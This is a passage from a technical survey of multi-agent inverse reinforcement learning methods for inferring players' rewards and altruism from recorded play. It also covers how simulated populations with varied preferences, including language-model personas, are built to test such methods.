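$$\min_{\|\theta\| \le c}\; \max_{\pi_i}\; \big[\, R_\theta(\pi_i) - R_\theta(\pi_i^E) \,\big],$$

where $\pi_i^E$ is the recorded player's policy, $R_\theta(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that a policy earns under the weights $\theta$, and $c$ limits the size of the weights. The inner step finds the policy that most outperforms the recorded chef under the current reward, and the outer step changes the reward to shrink that advantage.

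A reward of zero everywhere also solves this problem, so the method's guarantees rest on a further condition called utility matching. A policy trained on the inferred reward must earn within $\epsilon$ of what the recorded player earns under every reward function that the observer considers possible. If this holds, no player in the recorded play could gain more than $\epsilon$ under the inferred rewards by changing only their own policy. In single-move games, if the recorded play was an exact equilibrium, $N$ players trained on the inferred rewards are also guaranteed to end up within $2N\epsilon$ of an equilibrium under the true rewards. The proof does not extend to Markov games in which players affect each other's states, as they do in nearly all Markov games of interest.

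Utility matching is hard when a player mixes actions. If a chef steps left half the time and this is exactly optimal, then left and right must be equally good. A program that optimises the inferred reward may therefore step left every time. Methods that train noisy policies avoid this problem.

Errors in the cloned policies also matter. Suppose each cloned policy misplaces at most a share $\eta$ of its probability in any state. Fu and colleagues' proof shows that this can change a player's total reward by up to

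$$\frac{2\, r_{\max}\,(N-1)\,\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For two chefs with rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the bound is 2, compared with a largest possible total reward of 10. This is a worst case, but it shows that small errors about a partner can add up over a long game.

The reduction replaces one $N$-player problem with $N$ one-player problems, and it works even if the game has several equilibria. It needs a simulator or a model of the game to try out policies against the cloned partners. Its main weakness is that the inferred reward cannot depend on what the others do. Fu and colleagues demonstrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing and each loses 10 if they crash. From a record in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, their program inferred that driver 1 gains 0.255 by swerving and driver 2 gains 0.267 by going straight,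 whatever the other driver does. These rewards omit the penalty for crashing, so they would predict a collision if driver 2 later met someone who also went straight. Fu and colleagues suggest restricting the possible rewards until play determines a single one, as in auctions where the only unknown is how much each bidder values the item.

### Telling recorded play from generated play

In 2019, Yu and colleagues introduced multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL), which uses neural networks and can handle large or continuous state spaces. Researchers still use it as a baseline. It grew out of an imitation method by Song and colleagues, in which a discriminator estimates the probability that a move came from the recorded players rather than from the programs imitating them. The programs learn to make moves to which the discriminator assigns a high probability. Once the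 imitation is perfect, the discriminator's estimate is 0.5 for every move, so it contains no information about rewards.

Yu and colleagues keep this contest but give each player's discriminator a particular form:

$$D_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{\exp f_i(s,\mathbf{a})}{\exp f_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + q_i(a_i \mid s)}.$$

Here $q_i(a_i \mid s)$ is the known probability that the generated player takes the action, and $f_i$ is a learned function. When $D_i$ reaches 0.5, $q_i$ matches the recorded player's policy and $f_i$ equals $\log q_i$. So $f_i$ still contains information about the recorded player's preferences when the discriminator's output no longer does.

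Suppose the recorded chef passes an onion 88% of the time and the generated chef starts by passing it half the time. The best possible discriminator gives a pass a 64% chance of coming from the recorded chef and a kept onion a 19% chance. The generated chef's training reward is the logarithm of the corresponding odds, which is 0.57 for passing and −1.43 for keeping, so it learns to pass more often. Once it also passes 88% of the time, both chances are 50%. At that point $f_i$ is $\log 0.88$ for passing and $\log 0.12$ for keeping, a difference of 2. For a chef with $\beta = 2$, the true difference in reward is 1. The method gives twice this because Yu and colleagues fix $\beta$ at 1, so the inferred reward includes the factor of 2.

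In longer games $f_i$ mixes the immediate reward with the value of what follows. Yu and colleagues therefore split it into two learned parts,

$$f_i = g_i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma\, h_i(s') - h_i(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. They take $g_i$ as the reward estimate and leave $h_i$ to absorb potential shaping. This has the same form as the softmax equation for the reward, with $h_i$ in the place of the state values. The split does not remove the ambiguity by itself, though. The potential from the onion example could end up in $g_i$ just as well as in $h_i$.

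MA-AIRL needs recorded play and a simulator of the game, but it does not need to know the simulator's transition probabilities. In each training round, the programs play the game with their current policies, the discriminators train on a mixture of recorded and generated moves, and the policies train on the new reward estimates. Yu and colleagues start the policies from behavioural cloning to reduce exploration. The method still has to retrain the policies and replay the game repeatedly, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MA-UITD* that such training can take a lot of computation and be unstable.

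Yu and colleagues also make an unusual assumption about the players. They introduce an equilibrium in which players take turns revising their actions, each choosing by softmax in response to the others' current actions. Eventually, the share of time spent on each combination of actions stabilises, and those shares are the equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player instead responds to the others' average behaviour.

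The difference shows up when the two chefs meet in the narrow aisle. At $\beta = 4$, chefs who could reply to each other's steps would pass safely 98% of the time, equally often on the left and on the right. The game has only this one equilibrium of Yu and colleagues' kind, but it has three QREs. Chefs who step at the same moment cannot reply to each other, and a pair may settle into keeping left. Each chef would then step left about 98% of the time, whatever the partner did. MA-AIRL would infer that both chefs prefer the left by about 3.8, even though they care only about not colliding.

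### Averaging over the other players' actions

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) do not use the contest. Their method, multi-agent marginal Q-learning from demonstrations (MAMQL), learns the Q-value of each action, which is the expected total discounted reward that follows it. For each player, MAMQL trains a critic, a program that estimates the value of every joint action, and averages the critic's estimates over the other players' policies. For example, passing an onion is worth 0.8 to the chef if the partner makes soup and −0.2 if not. The partner cooks nine times in ten, so the average value is 0.7.

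Reinforcement learning normally goes from rewards to Q-values. MAMQL goes the other way, with a technique from one-player problems called inverse soft Q-learning. At $\beta = 1$, the averaged values $\bar{Q}_i$ determine the player's softmax policy, the value of each state and the expected immediate reward:

$$V_i(s) = \log \sum_a \exp \bar{Q}_i(s,a), \qquad \bar{R}_i(s,a) = \bar{Q}_i(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big].$$

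If passing the onion has a Q-value of 0.7, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the next state has a value of 1, the immediate reward for passing is $0.7 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.2$, which represents the chef's effort. Because a program can calculate rewards from Q-values this way, it can adjust the Q-values until the softmax policies fit the recorded play, without solving for the best policy under any candidate reward.

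According to Zhang and colleagues, MAMQL obtains an explicit reward function by minimising a separate loss after learning the values, and its published training procedure also generates new data by playing the game. Like MA-AIRL, it therefore needs a simulator. It also needs a finite list of possible actions, because the formula for $V_i$ sums over all of them, which excludes cases such as a driver who can turn the wheel by any angle.

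Neither MA-AIRL nor MAMQL accounts for uncertainty about $\beta$, so Villin and Dimitrakakis had to give both methods its true value when testing them. The methods also have no built-in way to combine records of the same player in different groups, which is the evidence that can distinguish altruism from intrinsic reward.

### Scoring whole sets of rewards

Villin and Dimitrakakis designed their two Bayesian methods around that evidence. Each method starts with a prior, the plausibility of each possible reward before the observer sees any play, and combines it with the records to get a posterior, the plausibility of each reward afterwards. The methods produce a collection of candidate intrinsic rewards and altruism levels, and the spread of the candidates shows how uncertain the inference is.

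The prior for intrinsic rewards is a bell curve centred on zero, so a state that the players never visit gets no reward unless other evidence supports one. The prior for altruism levels is uniform over a chosen range, and the prior for $\beta$ is exponential. Villin and Dimitrakakis draw candidates from the posterior using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a candidate in the direction that makes it more plausible and adds some random noise. Over time, this process visits each region of possible rewards roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

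#### Direct reward posterior (DRP)

DRP judges a candidate by the play it predicts. For each group, the program computes the QRE that the candidate rewards would produce and looks up the probability of every recorded move. Writing $\mathcal{D}_g$ for the record of group $g$ and $\mathcal{X}$ for all the records together, the posterior is

$$P(R \mid \mathcal{X}) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_g \prod_{(s,\mathbf{a}) \in \mathcal{D}_g} \int \pi^*_{R^g}(\mathbf{a} \mid s; \beta)\, dP(\beta).$$

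A player's intrinsic reward and altruism level are the same in every group, so a candidate that explains a chef's behaviour with one partner but not with another gets a low score.

This method is close to the direct search that the other methods avoid. It must compute a new equilibrium for every group each time the candidate changes, and it can go wrong when the game has more than one equilibrium. The formula also averages over $\beta$ separately for each move, as if the players drew a new $\beta$ every time they acted. As written, it does not use the record to infer the players' $\beta$.

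#### Policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP)

PORP estimates the players' policies from the record, so it never computes an equilibrium. It first samples plausible policies for each group. If a chef has passed the onion 88 times out of 100 in some state, nearly all the sampled policies have the chef pass it close to 88% of the time in that state. If the chef has been in that state only three times, the samples vary widely around a prior that treats all actions alike.

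In the next step, the program weighs each candidate reward by how nearly optimal the sampled policies would be if the players had that reward. With $K$ sampled joint policies $\hat{\pi}_{g,k}$ for each group, the posterior is approximately proportional to

$$\prod_g \sum_{k=1}^{K} \int P(R^g)\, e^{-c\,\Delta_{R^g,\beta}(\hat{\pi}_{g,k})}\, dP(\beta).$$

The gap $\Delta$ is zero if the policies form a QRE under the candidate reward and grows as they move away from one. The constant $c$ sets how strictly the method penalises a gap. Here the average over $\beta$ covers a group's whole joint policy at once, so values of $\beta$ that fit the group badly contribute little. (The formula leaves out a normalising factor that differs between policies. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that it is nearly constant with their preferred gap.)

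Villin and Dimitrakakis define two gaps. The QRE imitation gap (QIG) measures how much any player could gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs:

$$\Delta^{\text{QIG}}_{R,\beta}(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i'} \sum_s \Big[ V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s) \Big].$$

The values include the entropy bonus, so the best alternative policy is itself noisy. The policy stability gap (PSG) compares each player's policy with a softmax response to the group's current behaviour:

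$$\Delta^{\text{PSG}}_{R,\beta}(\pi) = \max_i \sum_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot \mid s; \beta)\big), \qquad \sigma_i(a \mid s; \beta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \bar{Q}_i^{\pi}(s,a)\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only when they are the same.

PSG takes less computation than QIG because it requires only the Q-values of the policies the players already have. In the 3,420-state kitchen, this means solving 3,420 linear equations for each player. QIG requires the best alternative policy, so the program must solve a full planning problem for every player each time it tries a new reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis left DRP and QIG out of their kitchen experiment because both would have taken too much computation.

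In a single-move game, QIG equals PSG divided by $\beta$. If a chef passes the onion 88% of the time, and a candidate reward makes passing and keeping equally good, the softmax response to that reward is to pass half the time. PSG is then 0.33, and QIG at $\beta = 2$ is 0.16. With $c = 10$ and PSG as the gap, this candidate gets about 4% of the weight of one that fits perfectly.

Dividing by $\beta$ makes the entropy bonus vanish as $\beta$ grows, so under a reward of zero everywhere, any policy becomes as good as any other and QIG shrinks towards zero. PSG under the same reward does not change with $\beta$. Since PORP averages over $\beta$, QIG penalises rewards close to zero less than PSG does, which may partly explain why PSG recovered rewards more accurately in Villin and Dimitrakakis's tests.

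Villin and Dimitrakakis say that PORP does not assume QRE behaviour, and it does tolerate departures from a QRE. But both gaps measure distance from a QRE, so a player's consistent bias would look like a difference in preferences. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is unclear whether the gaps capture human irrationality. DRP and PORP also both require the game's transition probabilities and store separate numbers for every state and action, which rules out continuous or very large games for now.

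### Learning from fixed recordings

A biologist with videos of two mice usually has no simulator of mice and no table of transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues developed multi-agent unilateral inverse temporal difference learning (MA-UITD) for this situation, and it learns from a fixed set of recordings and can handle continuous movements.

The method assumes that a player's reward depends on the state that the players arrive in, and that it is a weighted sum of features,

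$$r_i(s') = \Phi(s') \cdot w_i.$$

A neural network learns the features $\Phi$, which all players share, and each player has a separate list of weights $w_i$. A penalty for an action itself, such as for the effort of passing an onion, counts toward the reward only if the next state contains a record of the action.

The method then estimates successor features, which are the discounted totals of each feature that a player can expect after taking an action:

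$$\bar{\Psi}_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s_1) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\,\Phi(s_3) + \cdots\big], \qquad \bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) = \bar{\Psi}_i(s,a_i) \cdot w_i.$$

Here $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ are the states that follow when player $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, and the expectation averages over what the player believes the others will do. Suppose one feature is 1 when a soup arrives at the counter and 0 otherwise. If passing the onion leads to a soup with probability 0.9, and the soup arrives five steps after $s_1$, the successor feature at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $0.9 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.53$. For a chef who gives soup a weight of 2, passing the onion is therefore worth about 1.06. The successor features describe an action's expected consequences, which the weights scale by how much the player cares about them.

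Two losses train these parts in alternation. The temporal-difference loss makes the successor features consistent from one step to the next. The estimate for the current move should match the features of the next state plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the player's next move:

$$\bar{\Psi}_i(s_t, a_{i,t}) \;\approx\; \Phi(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, \bar{\Psi}_i(s_{t+1}, a_{i,t+1}).$$

Everything else in this comparison comes from the recording. Each recorded step contains one sample of what the others did and how the environment responded, so the algorithm can average over many steps instead of modelling the other players or the environment. Zhang and colleagues adapted this idea from a single-player method that Filos and colleagues published in 2021.

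The contrastive loss compares the action that the player took with $K$ alternatives and favours weights that give the real action a higher value:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(q^+/\tau)}{\exp(q^+/\tau) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(q_k^-/\tau)},$$

where $q^+$ is the value of the recorded action and $q_k^-$ the value of alternative $k$. With three alternatives, the loss is 1.39 when all four actions have the same value, and it falls to 0.34 when the recorded one is worth 2 more than the others at $\tau = 1$. A few alternatives stand in for the sum over all possible actions, which is how the method copes with continuous movement. When the list of actions is short, Zhang and colleagues use the full sum.

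In the experiments with continuous actions, the alternatives are actions that the same player took at other moments. As a result, the loss favours values that reflect how much more common an action is in the current state than in general. If a mouse turns left nine times in ten wherever it is, the real actions and the alternatives look alike, and minimising the loss does not lead the method to infer that the mouse prefers turning left. Comparing against actions drawn evenly from the whole range would avoid this.

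Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to model what players believe about each other, including equilibrium and limited-depth reasoning. To fit the recordings, however, they assume that each player's beliefs match the others' recorded behaviour. Combined with softmax choice, this assumption defines a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). The method would therefore infer the wrong preferences for a mouse that misjudges its partner. Zhang and colleagues claim only to find rewards compatible with the behaviour, and they warn that estimates for states outside the recordings depend largely on the design of the neural network.

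The observer can also be one of the players. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) considers a learner who knows its own reward and tries to infer an expert's reward by playing alongside them. The learner must also decide how to act towards the expert, which depends on what the expert wants, and the paper treats these two tasks as nested optimisation problems. Such a learner could in principle vary its own behaviour to find out more about the expert's reward, much as pairing a chef with a new partner reveals more about the chef's preferences.

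### Very large populations

With thousands of players, even listing the joint actions becomes impossible. Mean-field methods assume that the players are interchangeable and replace them with the mean field, the share of the population in each state. Each player then responds to the mean field, and these responses together must produce that same mean field.

Earlier researchers had reduced the whole population to a single decision-maker, whose state is the mean field, whose action is a policy for everyone and whose reward is the population's average. *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this reduction is valid only when the players cooperate fully. A single decision-maker would choose whatever is best for the population on average, but self-interested players often end up with a lower average reward.

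Inference can go wrong if it assumes that a central planner coordinates players who actually choose for themselves. For example, drivers might choose between a wide road, which always takes one hour, and a narrow road, which takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. A planner would send half the drivers down each road and cut the average to 45 minutes. If an observer knew the narrow road's travel times, saw everyone on it and assumed a planner had sent them there, they would have to conclude that taking the wide road is as bad for drivers as at least two hours of travel, though it takes only one.

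Chen and colleagues instead infer the reward of one representative player. They hold the observed crowd's behaviour fixed and look for a reward under which the player's recorded behaviour earns more than the alternatives would. This per-player reduction works better for a crowd than for a few cooks in a kitchen, because one driver among a million has almost no effect on the rest.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, extend the approach to noisy players, using a discriminator of the same form as MA-AIRL's. They note that noise guarantees a single equilibrium only if it is large enough relative to the rewards, which matches the aisle example. They assume that the observed play comes from a unique equilibrium. Both papers also give every member of the population the same reward function, so their methods can infer what a typical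 driver wants but not how drivers differ.

### What each method needs

The table compares the methods for small groups. "Simulator" means a working copy of the game that a program can play, and "known dynamics" means that the observer has the game's transition probabilities. DRP and PORP don't need a separate simulator only because they already require these probabilities, which are usually harder to obtain.

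| Method | Simulator | Known dynamics | Discrete actions only | Assumption about play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-player reduction | Yes, or a model of the game | Depends on the one-player method | No | Nash equilibrium, at least approximately |
| MA-AIRL | Yes | No | No | A unique equilibrium of players who reply to each other's current actions |
| MAMQL | Yes | No | Yes | Softmax responses to the others' policies |
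| DRP | No | Yes | Yes | QRE |
| PORP | No | Yes | Yes | Close to a QRE |
| MA-UITD | No | No | No | Softmax responses to the others' recorded behaviour |

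## How simulated players with varied preferences are built

To test an inference method against hidden ground-truth rewards, researchers need a population of simulated players. They choose a family of reward functions, draw one for each player, find policies that pursue those rewards, and record the players' games. Most of the populations described here were built for other purposes, such as training AI partners or testing video games, so some suit this procedure better than others.

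### Weights on other players' rewards

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed an idea from social psychology. They gave each player a social value orientation, which is a preferred division of reward between the player and everyone else, written as an angle:

$$\theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\big|.$$

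The angle $\theta_i$ describes how the reward is actually divided between player $i$ and the others. It is 0° if player $i$ gets everything, 45° if the others get as much on average as player $i$, and 90° if player $i$ gets nothing. The player maximises $U_i$, which is its own reward minus a penalty for any difference between $\theta_i$ and its preferred angle $\theta_i^{\text{SVO}}$.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 neural networks to gather apples in random groups of five. In one game, a patch of apples dies if the players pick every apple in it. In the other, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river. The preferred angles came from bell curves with means between 15° and 75° and standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. In the populations they examined closely, players with higher angles spared more apples or did more cleaning, but still acted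 somewhat more selfishly than their angles specified.

These angles cannot be converted into altruism levels. If the others' average reward rises from 1 to 3 while a 45° player still gets 1, the division moves from 45° to 72° and the player's $U_i$ falls. A player with an altruism level $\lambda$ of 1 would prefer the new division.

*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) also uses weighted sums, but draws a separate weight for each pair of players. Player $i$ pursues $\sum_j T_{ij} r_j$, where $T$ is a table of weights that changes every episode. To build the table, Baker splits the players into random teams, draws weights between 0 and 1 within each team, and rescales each player's weights to add up to 1. A player who draws 0.8 for itself and 0.4 for its only teammate gets weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which is the same preference as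 $\lambda = 0.5$. Unlike a single altruism level, such a table can describe a chef who favours a friend over a stranger. Baker used no negative weights, although the method allows them.

Each player sees only a noisy version of the table, so it has to work out from the others' behaviour who is on its side. Because the policy takes the table as an input, a researcher can train one network and then have it play with any set of weights, including purely selfish ones.

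Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed the assumption that players can see each other's rewards. Each player learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happening to the others. The player then keeps a running total $x_j$ of the rewards it estimates for each player $j$, in which older rewards gradually fade, and adds one of three social terms to its own reward:

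$$\begin{aligned}
\text{benevolence:}\quad & \alpha\,\bar{x}_{-i}\\
\text{social value orientation:}\quad & \alpha\,(\cos\varphi\; x_i + \sin\varphi\;\bar{x}_{-i})\\
\text{inequity aversion:}\quad & -\tfrac{1}{n-1}\textstyle\sum_{j\ne i}\big(\alpha_1\max(x_j-x_i,0)+\alpha_2\max(x_i-x_j,0)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In the last term, $\alpha_1$ is the dislike of being behind and $\alpha_2$ the dislike of being ahead. The social value orientation here is a weighted sum, unlike McKee and colleagues' measure of the same name. An angle $\varphi$ of 45° gives equal weight to both parts of the social term, but the player's own reward also counts outside that term. With $\alpha = 1$, and ignoring the fading, the player's altruism level is therefore $0.71/1.71 \approx 0.41$ rather than 1.

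Under this scheme, a chef who values a soup at 1 treats a partner's soup as worth 1 even if the partner values it at 2. In Villin and Dimitrakakis's model, players know each other's intrinsic rewards, so they don't make this mistake.

Mohamed and colleagues also tried a version that leaves the reward unchanged and adds the estimates to the policy update formula. They note that this version does not follow the gradient of any fixed social objective. It can produce cooperative players, but they would have no true social reward to compare with the inferred one.

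### Random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis designed their populations to test inference. They generated games at random, drawing the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Each player's intrinsic reward was 1 for a random subset of state-action pairs and 0 for the rest. The altruism level was equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5. They then computed a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for each group, using a rationality parameter $\beta$ that they hid from their own methods.

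The main set of games has 512 states, five actions and three players at a time, drawn from four, so there are four possible groups. With 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, split evenly between the groups, an observer sees each group in each state about 98 times on average. The other set has 16 states and four players at a time, drawn from six, so there are 15 possible groups.

The wide range of altruism levels makes most of these players extreme. Four in five put more weight, positive or negative, on the others' average reward than on their own. Two in five would give up a unit of their own reward to lower the others' average reward by one unit. Only one in twenty has an altruism level between −0.25 and 0.25.

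Random transitions also make the players' rewards easier to identify than in a kitchen game, because every player's action affects every transition, whereas in a kitchen some parts of the state, such as what a chef is holding, may depend on one player alone.

### Bonuses and penalties for events

Players who all want the team to succeed can still have different tastes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing how well AI players cooperate with strangers, add these tastes to a shared team reward $r$:

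$$r_w(s,\mathbf{a}) = r(s,\mathbf{a}) + w \cdot e(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

The list $e(s,\mathbf{a})$ records which events have just happened, such as a chef picking up an onion, and $w$ gives the player's bonus or penalty for each. Wang and colleagues limit how large the weights can be and how many can be nonzero. They keep the team reward in the formula so that a player with unusual preferences does not sabotage the game. One player learns to maximize $r_w$ while the others simultaneously learn to maximize $r$, which approximates a Nash equilibrium.

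*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) applies this idea to a kitchen with nine adjustable preferences, each of which the designers either encouraged or discouraged. For plating, washing plates, delivering, chopping, potting rice or grilling, a chef receives a reward of 20 each time if the act is encouraged and a penalty of 30 if it is discouraged. For taking mushrooms, rice or meat from a dispenser, the reward is 10 and the penalty is 15. The designers divided the preferences into three categories and trained eight chefs for each, 24 in all. Covering every combination of the nine preferences would have taken 512 chefs.

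The study compares these chefs with two populations of the same size whose variety comes from chance. For each, the designers trained eight networks from different random starting points and saved a copy of each network after a third of its training, after two thirds and at the end. One population also received a training bonus for varied behaviour. Apart from that bonus, all of these chefs have the same reward. A partly trained chef that rarely delivers a dish values deliveries as much as a fully trained one, but an inference method could easily infer that it dislikes delivering. These populations could therefore be used to test whether a method infers differences in preference that don't exist, but not whether it detects real ones.

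An AI cooperator trained with the event-preference chefs scored highest in all four kitchens. In an open kitchen it averaged 842 points, against 710 and 721 for cooperators trained with the other two populations. In a kitchen with a hallway it barely led, with 643 against 636 and 641. The cooperators were tested with 12 other event-preference chefs, so the one that had trained with chefs of that kind had an advantage.

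Wang and colleagues ranked five training algorithms by how well the resulting players did with human partners, and again by how well they did with event-preference partners. In one kitchen the two rankings were identical, while the ranking from partners trained to copy human play had a correlation of only 0.60 with the human-partner ranking. In another kitchen the correlation was 0.90 for both kinds of simulated partner. Event-preference chefs may therefore be good stand-ins for people when comparing AI players, but we can't tell from the rankings whether people's preferences resemble a list of bonuses and penalties.

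### Aiming at a style of play

A bonus for collecting coins tells a player to collect more of them, but a designer may want a player who gets about 40% of its score from coins. Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, therefore give each player a target style $b^*$. They use a two-against-two game in which players score by collecting coins, collecting diamonds and killing opponents. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe a style: the shares of the score from coins, diamonds and kills, the total score relative to a maximum, the average distance from the teammate, and the share of the map visited. With $b_t$ as the player's style so far in the game, the reward at each step is

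$$r_t = \kappa\,\frac{\lVert b_{t-1} - b^*\rVert - \lVert b_t - b^*\rVert}{\lVert b^*\rVert}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ is 10. If $b^*$ has length 1 and a move reduces the player's distance to its target from 0.5 to 0.4, the player earns 1. A single network receives the target as an input, so it can play any style without retraining.

Players came closest to their targets on the measures related to score. Distance from the teammate was the hardest to control, because the teammate was pursuing a different target. Players also tended to exceed their targets for roaming.

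Most of this reward is potential shaping. Let $\phi(b)$ stand for $-\kappa\lVert b - b^*\rVert / \lVert b^*\rVert$. Then

$$r_t = \phi(b_t) - \phi(b_{t-1}) = \big[\gamma\phi(b_t) - \phi(b_{t-1})\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\phi(b_t).$$

The part in square brackets is a shaping term, so in a game without an end, only the remainder would affect play. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the remainder is a small penalty at every step for being away from the target. An inference test on these players should therefore compare the inferred target with the true one, since the rewards at each step could differ widely without changing behaviour.

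The sampling method also biases the targets towards coins. Cilan and Özgövde draw the coin share uniformly between 0 and 1, then draw the diamond share from what is left and assign the rest to kills. On average, coins therefore make up half of the target, and diamonds and kills a quarter each.

### Personas for language models

A designer can also describe a player in words and have a language model play that role. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, did this with GPT-4o and compared its choices with human play on a large scale. They began with a game where two players each request an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. They wrote prompts for different depths of strategic reasoning and found the mixture of prompts that best fitted a set of fewer than 200 human choices.

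Manning and Horton then generated 883,320 new games, picked 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people each play one. In the average game, the prompted players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without the prompts, and 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium did. Personas based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types could match human play in one version of the original game, but not in others.

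Because the games were a random sample, this is good evidence about how people first respond to an unfamiliar game of this kind. It does not extend to repeated play, and the prompts varied how players reason rather than what they want. Manning and Horton suggest preference prompts for games about sharing money, such as "you are self-interested but fair". But the experimenter knows only the wording of such a prompt, not what reward function the model's choices would maximise, or whether one exists. There is therefore no ground-truth reward against which to measure the error in an inferred one.

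Other studies build personas from behavioural data. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) describes each player by 21 behavioural indicators and tests the players in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a way to split some money and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The personas made the simulated players act more like people, mainly as responders. A gap remained for proposers, whose offers depend on both what they want and what they expect the responder to accept.

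*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) draws 3,691 profiles from 366 games in which people decided how much to pay into a shared account. It compares simulated groups with human ones by their efficiency, a scale of group earnings on which 0 is what the group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone contributed fully. This is a weak check on individual preferences because, in a simple version of the game, a group reaches 0.5 whether everyone contributes half of their money or half of the members contribute everything and the rest nothing.

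Repeated games have exposed this weakness. According to *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), language models can reproduce group-level cooperation without reproducing the differences between individuals. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested smaller open-source models with fixed and with changing partners. None of them consistently matched both how often people cooperated and how people responded to a change of partners. An observer needs to see that response to separate altruism from intrinsic reward. The leading models of late 2026 may do better, but matching average cooperation would not be enough to show it.

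The format of a persona may matter as well as its content. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes checking this by presenting the same persona as prose, as a list or as a table. Any change in the player's behaviour is then due to the format rather than the preference.

### Variety in reward and variety in play

An experimenter can measure how much the simulated players' rewards vary from the settings, for example from the spread of altruism levels or the number of different bonus lists. Differences due only to potential shaping should not count. To measure how much the players' behaviour varies, the experimenter has to use recordings of their play.

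Wang and colleagues count how often each event happens in a player's games and treat the counts as a list $\theta_i$. They then compute the similarity of every pair of players and take the determinant of the resulting table:

$$K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j, \qquad \text{diversity} = \det K.$$

If one chef only chops, giving the list (1, 0), and another only delivers, giving (0, 1), the determinant is 1. It falls to 0.36 if the second chef's list is (0.8, 0.6) instead, and to 0 if the two lists are identical. But doubling both chefs' counts multiplies the determinant by 16, so busier players can look more varied. The determinant is also always 0 when there are more players than kinds of event, so it could not measure variety among 24 chefs using nine kinds of event.

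Partners can behave differently even when the best response to them is the same. Wang and colleagues therefore also apply the determinant to the best responses, and choose test partners by that score. Inferring altruism requires partners that differ in how they change the consequences of a chef's actions, and neither version of the determinant measures that difference directly.

Drawing reward weights evenly at random does not produce an even spread of play styles. Cilan and Özgövde trained a comparison network, based on an earlier method called CARI, whose reward was a weighted sum of their six style measures, with weights drawn this way. Over 1,000 test games, its styles clustered near the edges of the range, because many different rewards lead to the same extreme style. For example, a player rewarded with 0.6 times its coin share plus 0.5 times its diamond share does best by collecting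 only coins, as does one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Cilan and Özgövde also trained a network only to maximise its score, and it settled on a single style.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that players with different rewards can play similarly. In a river-cleaning game with five players, they gave two players a reward of 2 per apple and the other three a reward of 1. The two ate about as many apples as the others. When apples are a player's only source of reward, doubling their value doubles its total reward, which gives a selfish player no reason to change its plans.

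Players with the same reward can also play differently. McKee and colleagues trained populations in which every player had a preferred angle of 90°. Most players did the work that benefited the group, while a few specialised in collecting the apples. In the apple-patch game, these populations scored 0.29 for equality of reward (1 is perfectly equal), compared with 0.97 for populations of 45° players.

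Training history can have a similar effect. Baker tested players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with purely selfish rewards. Players who had trained only with selfish rewards always defected. Those who had trained with random weights on each other's rewards cooperated with one another and defected more against a player who always defected. An observer might mistake the second group for altruists, although both groups had the same selfish rewards during the test.

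### Choices that affect the inference

The populations also differ in how their policies arise and who plays with whom.

| Population | Source of policies | Partners in play | Preferences covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villin and Dimitrakakis, random games | Solved QRE | Up to all possible groups | $\lambda$ from −5 to 5 |
| McKee and colleagues | Training | A new random group each episode | Angles from 0° to 90° |
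| Baker | Training | New random teams each episode | Weights of zero or more |
| Event-preference chefs | Training | One partner trained to suit each chef | 24 combinations of tastes |
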